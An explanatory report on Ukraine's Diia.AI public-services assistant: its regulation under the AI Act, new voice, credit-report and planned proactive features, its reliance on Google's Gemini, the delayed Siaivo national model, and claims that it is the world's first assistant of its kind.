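The AI Act sets duties according to risk. A chatbot normally falls into the limited-risk category, where the main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Diia.AI would probably belong in this category with the services it had at the app launch, and its name and the ministry's publicity already make it obvious that it is AI.

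The assistant would move into the high-risk category if the state used it to assess whether people were eligible for benefits or public services. Explaining the conditions of a veterans' grant would not count as such an assessment, but deciding that a particular veteran does not qualify would. Some proactive services could come close to assessing eligibility. If software chooses whom to offer a benefit, anyone it overlooks may never learn that they could have applied.

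For a high-risk system, the ministry would need to manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Act would also help with appeals, because anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected violation, and people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system. A Ukrainian version would need an authority to receive those complaints.

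That authority is supposed to be the regulator the government described to the OECD, provisionally called the National Commission for the State Regulation of Digital Spheres. It would cover AI, digital markets, data governance, access to public information and online child protection. The government expected parliament to pass the law creating it by the end of 2026. Its remit overlaps with that of the commission in bill 6177, so parliament will have to choose between them or divide the work.

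### The OECD's assessment

The OECD's review is the most detailed outside assessment of how Ukraine governs its own use of AI, but it covers developments only up to June 2025, when Diia.AI was still a plan. It is broadly favourable about the country's digital services and credits Ukraine with guidelines for public servants, a sandbox for testing AI products and a signature on the Council of Europe's AI convention. However, it also finds substantial gaps in oversight and risk management.

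Ukraine had no dedicated AI supervisory body and no central register of government AI systems. An expert committee coordinated AI projects but had no authority to monitor them across government. Public tenders for AI contained no specific clauses on ethics, performance or risk. The OECD also found that some pilots, including chatbots, had started before anyone had published an impact assessment. It recommends assessing each public AI project before it begins and suggests more openness about how the systems work, especially the riskiest ones. Britain requires public bodies to publish details of the algorithms they use in making decisions, and the Netherlands keeps a public register.

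The OECD found that Ukraine tracked use, satisfaction and cost savings, but had no standard system for monitoring how AI affected outcomes such as error rates. Most countries do not monitor the performance of AI in government either. The OECD cites Singapore as an example of better practice because it tracks user feedback and the performance of its government websites and digital services on a single dashboard.

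A dashboard of that kind would show when Diia.AI was slow or unpopular, but it would miss much of the wrong advice, because users who ask about a rule usually cannot tell when the answer misstates it. To measure how often the advice is wrong, specialists would have to check the answers in a random sample of conversations against the rules in force at the time. Those conversations would include what people had told the state about their homes, debts and families, so the ministry would need to mask personal details before anyone read them.

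## Functions added between June and December 2026

After the app launch, the ministry added a voice feature to Diia.AI on the portal and a credit report in the app. It also had a more ambitious plan for Diia to offer people services before they ask, but had not yet introduced any such service by the end of November.

The first additions to the app received little publicity. In a column for 24 Kanal on 15 July, Koval wrote that, besides checking traffic fines, the assistant in the app could already pull up a child's birth certificate, share a car's registration document with another person or make a donation to the armed forces. These are probably shortcuts to functions elsewhere in the app, but a misunderstanding is more serious when the assistant is sharing a document or sending money. Koval did not describe how the assistant asks users to confirm either action.

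### Voice on the portal

The portal gained a voice function on the day Koval's column appeared. Users press a button marked with a sound wave and ask their question aloud, and the assistant gives its answer in both speech and text. Voice stays off until the user confirms it in the settings, and a filter removes background noise, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation.

The ministry developed the function with ElevenLabs, a company known for synthetic voices. Fedorov was discussing the integration in November 2025, eight months before the launch. ZN.UA's *Diia.AI has learned to understand users' voice requests* (2026) notes that voice had been part of the plan from the start.

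People can do by voice what they could already do on the portal by typing. Koval gave the example of someone who asks for a certificate of no criminal record. The assistant opens the right page, but the user still has to apply there.

Koval said the voice function was for older people, people with impaired sight and anyone too busy to type. InternetUA added people with impaired movement and those who struggle with small print. The ministry has not published a trial with any of these groups or said how many people use the function.

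The benefit of voice probably varies a lot between users. A blind person who uses the portal is likely to have a screen reader already, which reads the page aloud, so spoken replies may add little. Someone who finds typing painful should gain more, although many phones and computers also offer dictation. An older person who sees poorly and has never set up a screen reader may gain the most, but must first read the screen to log in, find the voice setting and switch it on.

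### Where the recordings go

The ministry told users that the assistant saves the text of their conversations, but not where the audio is processed or whether anyone keeps the recordings. This matters because speaking to Diia.AI involves two steps that typing does not.

The first is speech recognition, which turns the user's words into text. Masking software of the kind described earlier works on text, so it can run only after recognition. If Olena Kovalenko, the invented user with the damaged flat, read out her name and tax number, the recognition software would receive both unmasked. This would be no worse than typing them if the software ran on Diia's own servers, but if it ran on an outside company's servers, that company would receive them too. The ministry credits ElevenLabs with speech synthesis but has not said whose software does the recognition.

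Diia can add a person's insurance record to a written reply without sending it to Gemini, but the speech synthesis software must receive the record to read it aloud. If that software runs on ElevenLabs' servers, the company would receive the record unless Diia left it out of the spoken version. The ministry says the spoken and written answers are the same.

Its assurance that personal data does not reach Gemini could therefore be true even if another company received some of that data. The ministry promises that all sensitive information stays inside Diia's perimeter, which would require both steps to take place there. A recording can also identify a speaker who gives no personal details, because the voice may be recognisable.

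### A credit report in the app

On 26 September the ministry announced that people could get their credit history from Diia.AI, this time in the mobile app. The report lists a person's loans and repayment record, which banks consult when deciding whether to lend. It comes from the Ukrainian Bureau of Credit Histories (UBKI), so the assistant now drew on a credit bureau as well as state registers.

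Finance.ua's *Credit history check added to Diia* (2026) describes how users can request their credit history through the assistant, which sends their verified tax number to the credit bureau UBKI. The bureau searches its database and checks whether the user is due a free report, which is available once a year. The app then produces a PDF that the user can save. Users who have already had this year's report learn the date of the next one. If the connection fails, the assistant suggests the bureau's website.

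Zakon i Biznes reports that people previously had to register with a credit bureau and wait a day for it to verify them. Getting a credit report through the assistant therefore saves more time than getting a residence extract, which already took only a few minutes through the app's menu. A second report within the year costs 90 hryvnias, but in early November users could not yet buy one through the assistant.

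Kyslyi said in an interview summarised by Zakon i Biznes that Diia.AI does not store the credit data. He presumably meant the report itself. Diia also promises a push notification exactly a year later, when the next free report is due, so either Diia or the bureau must record when the person requested the report.

The service is most useful to someone who suspects that a fraudster has borrowed in their name. UBKI's *Five reasons for knowing your credit history* recommends checking for unknown loans and says the bureau will explain how to correct a mistake. Diia.AI will also tell users where to turn about a loan they did not take out, but it will not file a complaint for them.

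A yearly report may reveal a fraudulent loan many months late. UBKI also recommends turning on credit history notifications in the Diia app or subscribing to its own StatusControl service, which warns people when someone tries to borrow in their name. The bureau has a commercial interest in promoting StatusControl, but a prompt warning protects people better than an annual check.

### Photos in chat, and voice in the app

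It is less clear which system began accepting photos in October. The headline of a 24 October update in the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *News and events* lists "Photos in Diia chat" and "new Diia.AI capabilities" separately. This suggests that the photo feature is in the help desk's chat, where a user could send a picture of an error message instead of describing it. But the headline is weak evidence, and the ministry also calls Diia.AI a chat.

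The answer affects which company's cloud receives the pictures, because the help desk's support consultant runs on Microsoft's and Diia.AI's model runs on Google's. In either case, software designed to mask typed text would miss the personal details in a photo of a passport or tax office letter. It would need to read the image first and then cover those details.

The mobile app probably did not have voice by the beginning of December. On 18 November, EconoTimes still described it as a target for the end of 2026, citing the ministry's October update, and the ministry's news list included no announcement of it up to 27 November.

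Some reports gave the impression that Diia.AI was already in the mobile app. Koval wrote in July that people could make requests in the app "by voice", and Ukrainianwall.com described the new function as a voice assistant in the app, but told readers to open the portal to use it. The portal also works in a phone's browser, so people can talk to Diia.AI on a phone without using the app, which may explain the confusion.

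### From requests to offers

The user has to initiate each of the functions above. The ministry also wants Diia to provide proactive services, which the state offers because of an event or a register entry. At the app's launch, the only proactive service in the assistant's chat was the notice of a traffic fine. Fines are easy because the police have already decided who should receive them. Offering benefits is harder because Diia has to identify who might qualify.

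Officials have described the idea with different examples, and several of them are less proactive than they first appear.

| Example | What would start it | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| A new entrepreneur (Ministry of Digital Transformation, October 2025) | The person wants to register a business | Suggest available grants |
| A new baby (RBC-Ukraine, March 2026) | The parent writes "I've had a baby" | List the paperwork and offer to apply for the BabyBox support package |
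| A kindergarten place (Ukrainianwall.com, July 2026) | The parent describes what they need | Check documents and medical data, and suggest a doctor's appointment if vaccinations are missing |
| A student or someone with a benefit status (Finance.ua, August 2026) | An entry in the state's records | Offer programmes open to that person |

In the baby and kindergarten examples, a parent first asks for help. The assistant would then usefully do more than the parent asked, but a parent who never opens the chat would hear nothing. The kindergarten example would also need a child's medical data, which is more sensitive than any data used by the three services the app offered at launch.

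The last example is the main change, and Ferchuk described it in an interview with Ekonomichna Pravda that Finance.ua reported in August. "The state has certain knowledge about a person," she said, such as that they are studying or have a particular social status. Diia could compare this with the state's programmes and offer the person what is available to them.

Ferchuk expected the first service of this kind by the end of 2026. She thought ordinary push notifications might be intrusive, so the team had not decided how the offers should look and planned to test several formats. The ministry will also survey the app's users to help decide which services to add first, according to InternetUA. As of 27 November, the ministry had not announced a launch.

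InternetUA wrote that the app would automatically offer people the programmes and payments they are entitled to, which goes further than what Ferchuk said. Being a student is rarely enough to establish entitlement, since a programme may also depend on age, income or place of study. An offer worded "you may qualify" would be more accurate and would leave the decision to the body that runs the programme.

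Ordinary software can find the people eligible for a programme without a language model. If a programme is open to full-time students under 25, the software can select them from their records, and students with identical records will get the same offer. Gemini would be more useful afterwards, when a student asks what the programme involves or how to apply.

### Paying small fines automatically

Kyslyi has suggested going further and letting the assistant pay fines. A user might tell it to pay any fine of up to 500 hryvnias as soon as it appears in the system. According to Ukrainianwall.com, he told Ukrinform that this would help people avoid having their fines doubled for late payment. He was describing a possible future service and gave no launch date.

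The 500-hryvnia limit was only an example, but it would make sense for speeding fines. At the January 2025 rates, the assistant would handle the 340-hryvnia fine, but the driver would have to look at the 1,700-hryvnia one, which exceeds the limit even at half price.

Automatic payment would need a different kind of consent from tapping a pay button, because the driver would be approving future fines rather than one they can see. The user should at least choose the card, the kinds of fine and the highest amount for each. A monthly limit would also be sensible, because ten fines of 400 hryvnias would each pass Kyslyi's test but cost 4,000 in total. General consent to use Diia.AI should not count as permission to spend money, and the user should be able to cancel automatic payment at any time.

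The assistant could send the photograph on the first day of the ten-day discount period and pay on the eighth unless the owner stops the payment. This would give an owner who was not driving a chance to object.

### The case for offers, and the risks

The best argument for proactive offers is that people cannot claim a benefit they have never heard of. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists unawareness of services and entitlements among the burdens of dealing with government, and suggests that AI agents could reduce it by continuously looking for entitlements and alerting people to them. An assistant that waits for questions helps much less, because a parent who doesn't know that the BabyBox exists is unlikely to ask for it.

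How much Ukrainians would gain depends on how many benefits go unclaimed, and the ministry has not given a figure when explaining its plan. An estimate for even one programme would help the ministry choose where to start and give it something better to measure than the number of offers sent.

kv.com.ua's *Ukraine is among the top five countries experimenting with the "agentic state"* (2026) reports that Luukas Ilves, who advised Fedorov on AI and co-founded the Agentic State initiative, considers inaction the main risk in using AI agents in government. He has a point about unclaimed benefits, since a family that doesn't claim a benefit loses money even when no software has made a mistake. He also expects tangible, system-wide results to take leading countries several years, which gives the ministry time to test its offers carefully.

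More applications would also mean more work for the offices that handle them. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI helping people send governments more or longer requests. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The researchers think the near-term risk is greatest for services that are financially attractive but complex, which seems to describe compensation for a damaged home. Ukraine would have an advantage over those courts because the ministry controls when offers go out and could send them in batches.

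Profiling is a more serious objection. To find everyone who might qualify for a disability programme, software has to search the records of people who never asked Diia for anything, and Ukraine's data protection act has no rules on profiling. An offer can also expose private information, for instance if a colleague sees a notification about a disability benefit on the recipient's phone. Showing such offers only inside the app or letting people turn them off by category would reduce this risk.

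Wrong register entries cause both mistaken offers and missed ones. A student who dropped out last year might receive an offer, apply, and be refused, wasting an afternoon. A student whose university never updated the record would receive nothing and might assume that the state had checked and found nothing. Such mistakes are probably not rare, given how many people have used Diia to update their residence data. If every offer showed the register entry it was based on, people who received one could spot an error. Those who received none would need a page showing what Diia had checked and which entries it had used.

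## Dependence on Google and the plan for a Ukrainian language model

The proactive offers and automatic payments that officials have described would mean more requests to Google's Gemini. AI companies normally charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word that a model processes. Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026), in *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*, reported for Reuters that Google currently gives the ministry free tokens for the assistant, so the state budget pays nothing. Kyslyi, who gave Reuters this information, also called Gemini an "interim" solution.

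The ministry wants models that run on servers under Ukrainian control, and it is developing one, Siaivo, with the telecom company Kyivstar. Siaivo has missed several target dates, and officials have given different accounts of whether it will run Diia.AI.

### What Ukraine gets from Google

Gemini gave the ministry a capable model straight away, so it could launch Diia.AI without waiting for Siaivo. In June 2025, less than three months before Diia.AI opened, the ministry and Kyivstar agreed to build Siaivo, and the latest plan is to release it in January 2027.

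Google's cloud also provided the capacity for the app launch, when 100,000 people used the assistant in a day. To serve them itself, the ministry would have needed many GPUs, the processors that run most language models. *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar* (Lo Nostro and Marchandon, 2026) reports that a regional director of Nvidia, which makes such processors, said at a conference in Gdańsk in June 2026 that Ukraine lacked the computing infrastructure to keep the value of its data at home. Nvidia has an interest in selling that infrastructure, but the government's plans to build some suggest that the director was right.

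Hardware in Ukraine would also need a steady power supply and protection from missiles. Kyslyi told Reuters that Google handles Diia's requests on servers in the European Union, so Ukraine does not have to defend the servers.

In his conversation with Google, Fedorov said that, besides the model, the two sides worked together on education, digital skills and support for startups. This makes the partnership more useful to Ukraine but more awkward to leave, since a dispute over one project could affect the others. Fedorov also called Diia.AI a "global case study", which may help explain why Google is willing to provide the tokens for free.

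Apolitical, citing a European Commission profile, reports that the ministry's AI centre said relying on a model that runs outside government raises long-term questions about cost, capacity and sovereignty. The centre also expected that keeping the assistant reliable as use grew would take sustained investment.

### Price and availability

Kyslyi's remark about free tokens is the closest thing to a published price, but it doesn't specify how many tokens Google provides, when the arrangement ends or what Ukraine would pay afterwards. The ministry would have little bargaining power if Google started charging once millions of people relied on the chat.

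By a rough estimate, Ukraine could afford the bill. In May 2026, Google's list price for Gemini 3.5 Flash was $1.50 per million tokens sent to the model and $9 per million tokens it generated. If each request sends 3,000 tokens, including the assistant's instructions and reference text, and each reply takes 300, one exchange would cost about 0.7 cents. At 5.5 million requests a month, the load estimated earlier for the app, the total would be about $40,000 a month, or just under half a million dollars a year. Long conversations would cost more, because the software usually resends the earlier messages with each new one. Using a cheaper version of Gemini would lower the total.

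An interruption is harder to guard against. An outage is only an inconvenience as long as people can still use the ordinary forms and menus. It would matter more if the state relied on the chat to notify people of fines or benefits with deadlines. The ministry does not seem to have announced whether the free tokens come with guaranteed capacity or uptime.

### When Google retires a model

Google sets an end date for each version of Gemini, and requests to a retired version fail. Diia.AI launched with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came out on 5 February 2025. An early edition of Google Cloud's *Model versions* gave its retirement date as 5 February 2026, five months after the assistant opened on the portal.

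Google later moved the shutdown date to 1 June 2026, according to a newer version of Google Cloud's schedule. A customer who had expected the shutdown on 31 March asked whether the new date was a mistake in *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a post on Google's developer forum.

The extension helped the ministry while it was preparing the app version. But the app opened on 14 May, 18 days before the portal's original model was due to stop working. The assistant kept gaining users throughout June, so the ministry must have changed models by then, unless Google made an exception for it.

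Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been a short-lived replacement. Google first planned to retire it on 17 June 2026 and in April postponed this to 16 October, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*. By late May, Google Cloud listed Gemini 3.5 Flash with no retirement date, but Google had released that version five days after the app launched. A team that chose 2.5 Flash for the app would therefore have had to plan another change within months, with another round of costly tests.

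Retiring a model can also raise costs. In *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, developers asked Google to keep 2.0 Flash or offer a successor at a similar price. They used it for simple tasks such as extracting data from documents, and complained that the replacements had no equally cheap mode without extra reasoning. Ukraine avoids such cost increases only while it has free tokens.

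### American jurisdiction

Google is an American company, so the US government could order it to cut off a foreign customer even if the servers are in Europe. By late June 2026, the government had already ordered Anthropic to cut access to its powerful new models.

Oleksii Kostenko, a legal scholar at Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences, argued that a foreign government could deprive a country of AI "by one decision" if the country's critical infrastructure depended on foreign models. He called this a strategic vulnerability for a country at war, according to ZN.UA's *The shutdown of new Claude models showed two risks for Ukraine* (2026). Kyslyi told Reuters that the order confirmed the need for "AI sovereignty".

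The comparison with Diia.AI is imperfect because the order concerned powerful models, while the assistant launched on a small, fast one that a government would have less reason to restrict. In a political dispute with Kyiv, however, the United States might restrict the small model anyway. Masking limits what Google or an American court could learn about users, but it could not keep the service running.

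Kyslyi favours models that Ukraine can install on its own infrastructure, whatever country they come from. This rules out Gemini in the long run, because Google offers it only as a remote service. Ukraine could still use Gemma, a family of smaller Google models whose weights anyone can download.

### Siaivo's missed dates

Kyivstar is paying for Siaivo, assembling the team and doing the technical work, while the ministry coordinates experts, prepares data and sets the ethical rules. Kyivstar will give the model to the state when it is ready, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. RazomUA's *70,000 Books from Archives and Zero Budget Hryvnias* reports that the company gets priority access in return. The state therefore spends no budget money on development but depends on a private company's priorities.

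The partners chose to adapt an existing model because training one from scratch would have taken far longer. Even so, they have repeatedly postponed the release. Ekonomichna Pravda described the early delays in June 2026 and gave the latest dates in its August report on the interview with Ferchuk, *Ministry plans to open public access to the national LLM "Siaivo" in January 2027*.

| Date of statement | Who made it | Target |
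|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The ministry | First version by December 2025 |
| March 2026 | Koval | Open beta in late spring 2026 |
| June 2026 | Ekonomichna Pravda, on the developers' plans | Development finished by mid-November 2026 |
| July 2026 | Kyslyi | Release in autumn 2026 |
| August 2026 | Ferchuk | Test version by the end of December 2026, public access in January 2027 |

In March the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine still promised the beta for late spring in *Siaivo*, its announcement of the name Ukrainians had chosen in a poll. The developers had not then finished even the small trial model. Andrii Zhelezniak of Kyivstar told Ekonomichna Pravda in June that this model, which has 4 billion parameters, was mainly a way to practise training and testing before the team spent more on a larger one. The trial model had entered closed beta testing by mid-June, according to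 Glavcom.

Bornyakov gave dev.ua several reasons for the delay. The ministry needed a legal basis for using other people's texts and did not want to build state services on a model without one. Kyivstar and the ministry also struggled to hire specialists and took time to choose a base model.

The larger model did make progress over the summer. Kyivstar said in its third-quarter investor release that Siaivo had reached a 26-billion-parameter version, as EconoTimes reported. In August InternetUA still reported that the team was using Gemma 3, while Ekonomichna Pravda named Gemma 4, which Google released in April. Gemma 4 includes a 26-billion-parameter model, whereas the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, so the team has probably moved to Gemma 4.

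This would make Siaivo cheaper to run. According to *Google released Gemma 4* (Lytvyn, 2026), Gemma 4 uses a "mixture of experts" design. Such a model contains many groups of weights but uses only some of them for each token. The 26-billion-parameter version uses about 4 billion at a time, so it needs the memory of a large model but much less computation.

### Archives, scans and volunteers

Siaivo's developers are collecting material from about 90 state bodies, research institutions, universities and media outlets. The state archives have supplied over 10 terabytes of historical documents, official acts and scholarly works, InternetUA reported in August. RazomUA puts the archives' contribution at nearly five times the size of the English Wikipedia, which would make it only about 100 gigabytes. The 10-terabyte figure may include scanned pages, which take up far more space than their text.

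Software must turn scans into text before they can be used for training, and it makes many errors on old or handwritten documents. On 9 November, InternetUA reported that the ministry was recruiting volunteers to check the recognised text against the originals and correct mistakes. That leaves little time before January, so the first public version may be trained without some of the archive material.

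The developers are also adapting the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Tokenizers designed mainly for English often break Ukrainian words into more pieces, so the model takes more steps to process the same sentence. A tokenizer better suited to Ukrainian would make Siaivo faster and cheaper to run, but wouldn't by itself improve its accuracy.

Old books and archives may help a model write natural Ukrainian and understand the country's history. But whichever model the assistant uses, it needs up-to-date reference texts to explain the current rules for selling a car through Diia.

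### How Siaivo might compare with Gemini

Neither Kyivstar nor the ministry seems to have published a test of Siaivo against Gemini in Ukrainian. A committee of more than 70 specialists is assessing Siaivo on language, culture and history, ethics and law, and science and technology. The developers also plan to compare it with other models in international rankings.

The best available evidence concerns its base model. In August the ministry's AI centre and outside researchers launched a ranking of language models' performance in Ukrainian, which tests translation, reading comprehension, school exam questions, logic and instruction-following. InternetUA reported that Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters was among the leaders, along with Lapa, from Ukrainian developers, and MamayLM, which the Bulgarian institute INSAIT adapted from Gemma 3. Kyslyi told Reuters that Gemma and models from the French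 company Mistral had matched models that can only be used remotely on many tests.

Large closed models do better on a different benchmark. Kompyuternoe Obozrenie's *Opus tops the ranking of models by knowledge of Ukrainian* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus first in November. Kyslyi accepts that it is hard for open models to match the answers of the biggest closed ones, but told 24 Kanal in June that they were already good enough for most tasks.

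Diia.AI mostly identifies services and explains rules from supplied text, so it does not need the best model available. Kyslyi said small models such as Gemma 4 gave decent answers without further training, and answered in the right context if developers connected them to the right sources. This weakens the case for waiting for Siaivo. The ministry could test an unmodified Gemma 4 in Diia.AI now and switch to Siaivo later if it proved better.

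None of the tests that InternetUA lists measures whether a model picks the right Diia service and fills in its inputs correctly. The ministry's test set of more than 50,000 messages to the assistant would be a better starting point for measuring this.

### Beyond.pl, the AI Factory and Kyivstar's computers

In March 2026 the ministry announced a second project that may be more relevant to Diia.AI than Siaivo. The ministry planned to work with Beyond.pl, a Polish data-centre company, to develop small models for particular fields. One would help courts draft decisions. Another, called "Diia AI LLM", would be trained on data about government services and power AI services in Diia (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia*, 2026).

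A small specialised model costs less to train and run, and developers could concentrate on the questions Diia's users ask. However, it would need retraining or good reference texts when rules changed, and it might do worse than Gemini when people described unusual circumstances. The ministry did not give a completion date or say which existing model it would start from.

Beyond.pl provides the GPUs for training, including those in Nvidia's DGX B200 machines. The ministry plans to use similar technology in its own AI Factory, a state computing centre it is developing with Nvidia. In March, Ovcharenko said the AI Factory would open later in 2026. EconoTimes still described it as a plan on 18 November.

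The government's schedule may be much longer. A draft of the Cabinet of Ministers' *Operational plan for implementing the AI Development Strategy in 2026–2028* (2026) sets a December 2028 deadline for putting the AI Factory into operation. The ministry may open part of it earlier, but there is no guarantee that Diia.AI will be able to use it soon.

Kyivstar has a separate plan for domestic computing. In June it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Economy Ministry, and its parent company, VEON, promised financial backing. Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, told Reuters that the first phase might cost tens of millions of dollars and require 3–5 megawatts or more. He called the military the biggest user of Ukrainian AI and said its computing could not run abroad.

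Diia.AI would need only a small part of this. At two bytes per parameter, a 26-billion-parameter model takes up 52 gigabytes, less than a third of the memory on one of a DGX B200's eight GPUs. The 5.5 million monthly requests in the earlier estimate average about two per second. Even if peak traffic were ten times higher, a few such machines could probably handle it, with spares at another site in case of a strike or power cut.

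Savings on Google's fees would not justify spending tens of millions of dollars for the assistant alone. The investment makes more sense if the army, courts and businesses share the hardware.

### Replacing Gemini in Diia.AI

If the ministry replaced Gemini, it could keep most of the surrounding software and would not need to change the registers. MCP's descriptions of services work with models from different companies, and Liquio processes an application the same way whichever model starts it.

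The developers would have to revise the parts that depend on how a particular model behaves:

- the instructions that tell it what to answer, what to refuse and when to ask for more detail
- any fine-tuning they had done on Gemini
- the guardrail, since a manipulative message that fails against Gemini might work against Siaivo
- the tests of whether the model chooses the right service, fills in the inputs and states the rules correctly

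They would probably have to do some of this twice, because the portal and app assistants have different architectures. Merging the two first, as the ministry plans, would save work.

A gradual switch would be safest. The ministry could run the new model alongside Gemini on a sample of masked requests and have specialists compare the answers without knowing which model produced them. It could then move a small share of users to the new model and keep Gemini as a backup. The ministry would also need engineers on call day and night, which Google now provides.

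If the model ran on servers inside Diia's perimeter, it could read a person's register entry and explain why it looked wrong. But it could also misquote the entry, and a successful attack might expose the entry. The ministry would do better to keep the masking at first and relax it one service at a time.

Officials have said they want to replace Gemini, but have not committed to a date or chosen a successor. InternetUA wrote in August that Siaivo would become the basis for Diia.AI. In her interview with Ekonomichna Pravda the same month, Ferchuk said of Siaivo, "I don't think this will be connected with Diia." She was answering a question about whether people would use it through the app or a separate interface, so she may have meant only that Siaivo would have its own website. In that case, it could still run the assistant. The ministry might instead use the Diia AI LLM for the assistant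 and keep Siaivo for other purposes.

### How independent would Ukraine be?

Siaivo would still depend a good deal on Google. Google was to supply both Gemma and the computing power for training, the latter through Vertex AI, according to ForkLog's *Ukraine to Develop Sovereign AI Using Google's Gemma Model*. The Gaze's *Ukraine Develops Independent AI System Using Google Open Framework* reported that the developers intended to move the finished model to local servers. Intelligent CIO Europe reported that Gemma was chosen partly to strengthen technological and economic ties with the United States. Kyslyi now worries that the United States could cut off access.

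But running a model on Ukrainian servers would remove several of the risks of using Gemini. Google could not switch off a copy that Ukraine had downloaded, and the ministry could keep the same version for as long as it liked. The ministry would pay for electricity, staff and hardware instead of tokens. It would still depend on Google for better versions of Gemma, and Google could stop releasing them openly. Other suppliers might not offer a replacement. China's top models dominate the market for open models, and Reuters reported in July that China was considering curbs on them.

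Dependence on Nvidia's hardware would cause problems more slowly. An export ban would not disable GPUs that Ukraine already owned, but it could prevent the ministry from replacing broken ones or adding capacity. To reduce this risk, the government's draft plan assigns several ministries to monitor partners' export rules and use diplomacy to keep Ukraine off restrictive lists for AI hardware and software.

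Hosting the model in Ukraine would also bring back the physical dangers that the country avoided by using foreign data centres. Kyslyi told 24 Kanal that data should stay in Ukraine. However, a model that the ministry controlled on rented servers in Poland would be safer from missiles. It would depend on a Polish company and European law, but that may be acceptable for an assistant that handles masked requests.

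The ministry could reduce its dependence on Google before the AI Factory is ready by keeping a tested copy of Gemma 4 on rented GPUs and switching to it if Gemini became unavailable, though the answers might be somewhat worse. The draft plan calls for a list of AI systems that must be able to work offline, due by December 2026. If Diia.AI were on the list, the ministry would need such a backup.

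## Ukraine's case for Diia.AI as a model for other governments

Ukrainian officials present Diia.AI as a model for other governments. In May 2026 Koval wrote that Ukraine was creating "a ready-made blueprint for the world", and Fedorov made a similar case to Google in October 2025. Both argue that people should be able to tell the state what they need in ordinary words, without searching menus, and that the state should eventually act before they ask. They see Diia.AI as proof that a whole country can start doing this during a war, with a commercial language model.

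### The agentic state

Google's Annette Kroeber-Riel reminded Fedorov that Diia had set out to make public services as simple as ordering a taxi. But users had to know which service to look for. Fedorov said a single request in the chat could now connect a person's need with the result.

He called the digital state "just the beginning". The real goal was an "agentic state", whose systems anticipate what people need and help them act. Fedorov adopted the term while working with Luukas Ilves, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Sets World Record on the Way to Becoming the AI Nation*, and announced in November 2025 that Ukraine would be the first such state. The newspaper explained that the AI would work out when someone was eligible for a benefit and start the process itself.

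Some officials use the term differently from others. Danylo Tsvok, the ministry's chief AI officer, told RBC-Ukraine that AI agents would handle the entire interaction between citizens and government agencies. In WIRED Greece's *From the digital state to the "Agentic State"* (2026), Koval described a change in the logic of public services that would let people get something from the state without having to understand how it works.

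Koval's version is the easiest to achieve, because an assistant that explains services well already provides part of it. Tsvok's requires agents that can complete almost any service, and the newspaper's requires the state to search its records for people who might qualify. Diia.AI has made the most progress on Koval's version and the least on the newspaper's. A government following Ukraine would need to decide which version to copy, since they differ greatly in cost and privacy risk.

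Koval has also described the plan as if it were further along. She writes in her opinion piece that algorithms help assemble a package of options for parents when a child is born, but in Tsvok's account, the parent first has to write to the assistant.

Fedorov's main advice to other governments was to work closely with technology companies. In *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, Tsvok called this a "joint-venture model", in which the government gains expertise and technology while companies get to develop products for millions of users. Ukraine had a lot to offer Google, including a national launch and a story the company could tell other customers. A small country or a regional government may not get the same terms and may, for example, have to pay for its tokens.

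### Was Diia.AI the world's first?

When the assistant opened on the portal in September 2025, UNN quoted the Ministry of Digital Transformation as saying Estonia, Singapore and Great Britain already had AI assistants, but only Ukraine's provided services in the chat. Root-Nation's *Ukraine Becomes the First Country in the World to Provide Public Services* added France and Japan to the list. Zelenskyy more cautiously called Diia.AI "one of the world's first" assistants of its kind. For the app launch, the ministry said Ukraine "remains the first country" with a national-scale assistant that works proactively and provides ready-made services in the chat.

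The comparison with Britain is correct. Britain's GOV.UK Chat was not open to the public in September 2025. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), users of the GOV.UK app gained access on 26 March 2026, and the official launch followed on 14 May, the same day that Diia.AI reached the Diia app. GOV.UK Chat answers questions using 80,000 pages of official guidance but does not complete services.

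The ministry did not name the Estonian and Singaporean systems it had in mind. Two likely candidates are Bürokratt and GoBusiness, which *Supporting regional entrepreneurship through the adoption of innovative technologies* (Plantera and Hirv, 2026) compares with Diia.AI. Estonia's Bürokratt is a network of AI agents, so a person can ask one agency a question and get an answer based on data from several. Singapore's GoBusiness uses data the state already holds to recommend support schemes to companies before they search for them.

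Neither description mentions a service completed in a chat, which supports the ministry's claim about delivery. Its claim to be first to work proactively is weaker, because GoBusiness already makes the kind of offer, based on state records, that Ukraine was still planning when Koval spoke to WIRED Greece in September 2026.

The ministry did not list two closer rivals. Abu Dhabi's government added an AI assistant to its TAMM platform in October 2024, more than ten months before Diia.AI opened. The Abu Dhabi Media Office said at the time that people could renew a vehicle licence, including choosing insurance, through "an end-to-end conversational experience". An official quoted by Aletihad claimed that Abu Dhabi was itself the first government to complete every step of a service in a chat.

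Apolitical's *TAMM* instead reports that the 2024 assistant answered questions and made recommendations, and that the government did not describe it as completing many services on people's behalf until October 2025. If that is right, Diia.AI was a month ahead. The Media Office's announcement is better evidence because it dates from the launch and names a specific service, though such announcements sometimes describe a feature before the public can use it.

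Albania's assistant, Diella, is the more serious rival because it is national. It launched on the e-Albania platform on 19 January 2025. According to the Albanian Government, Diella had recorded 972,000 interactions by September, and 36,000 documents from the platform carried its digital seal. The government later gave Diella the title of minister for artificial intelligence.

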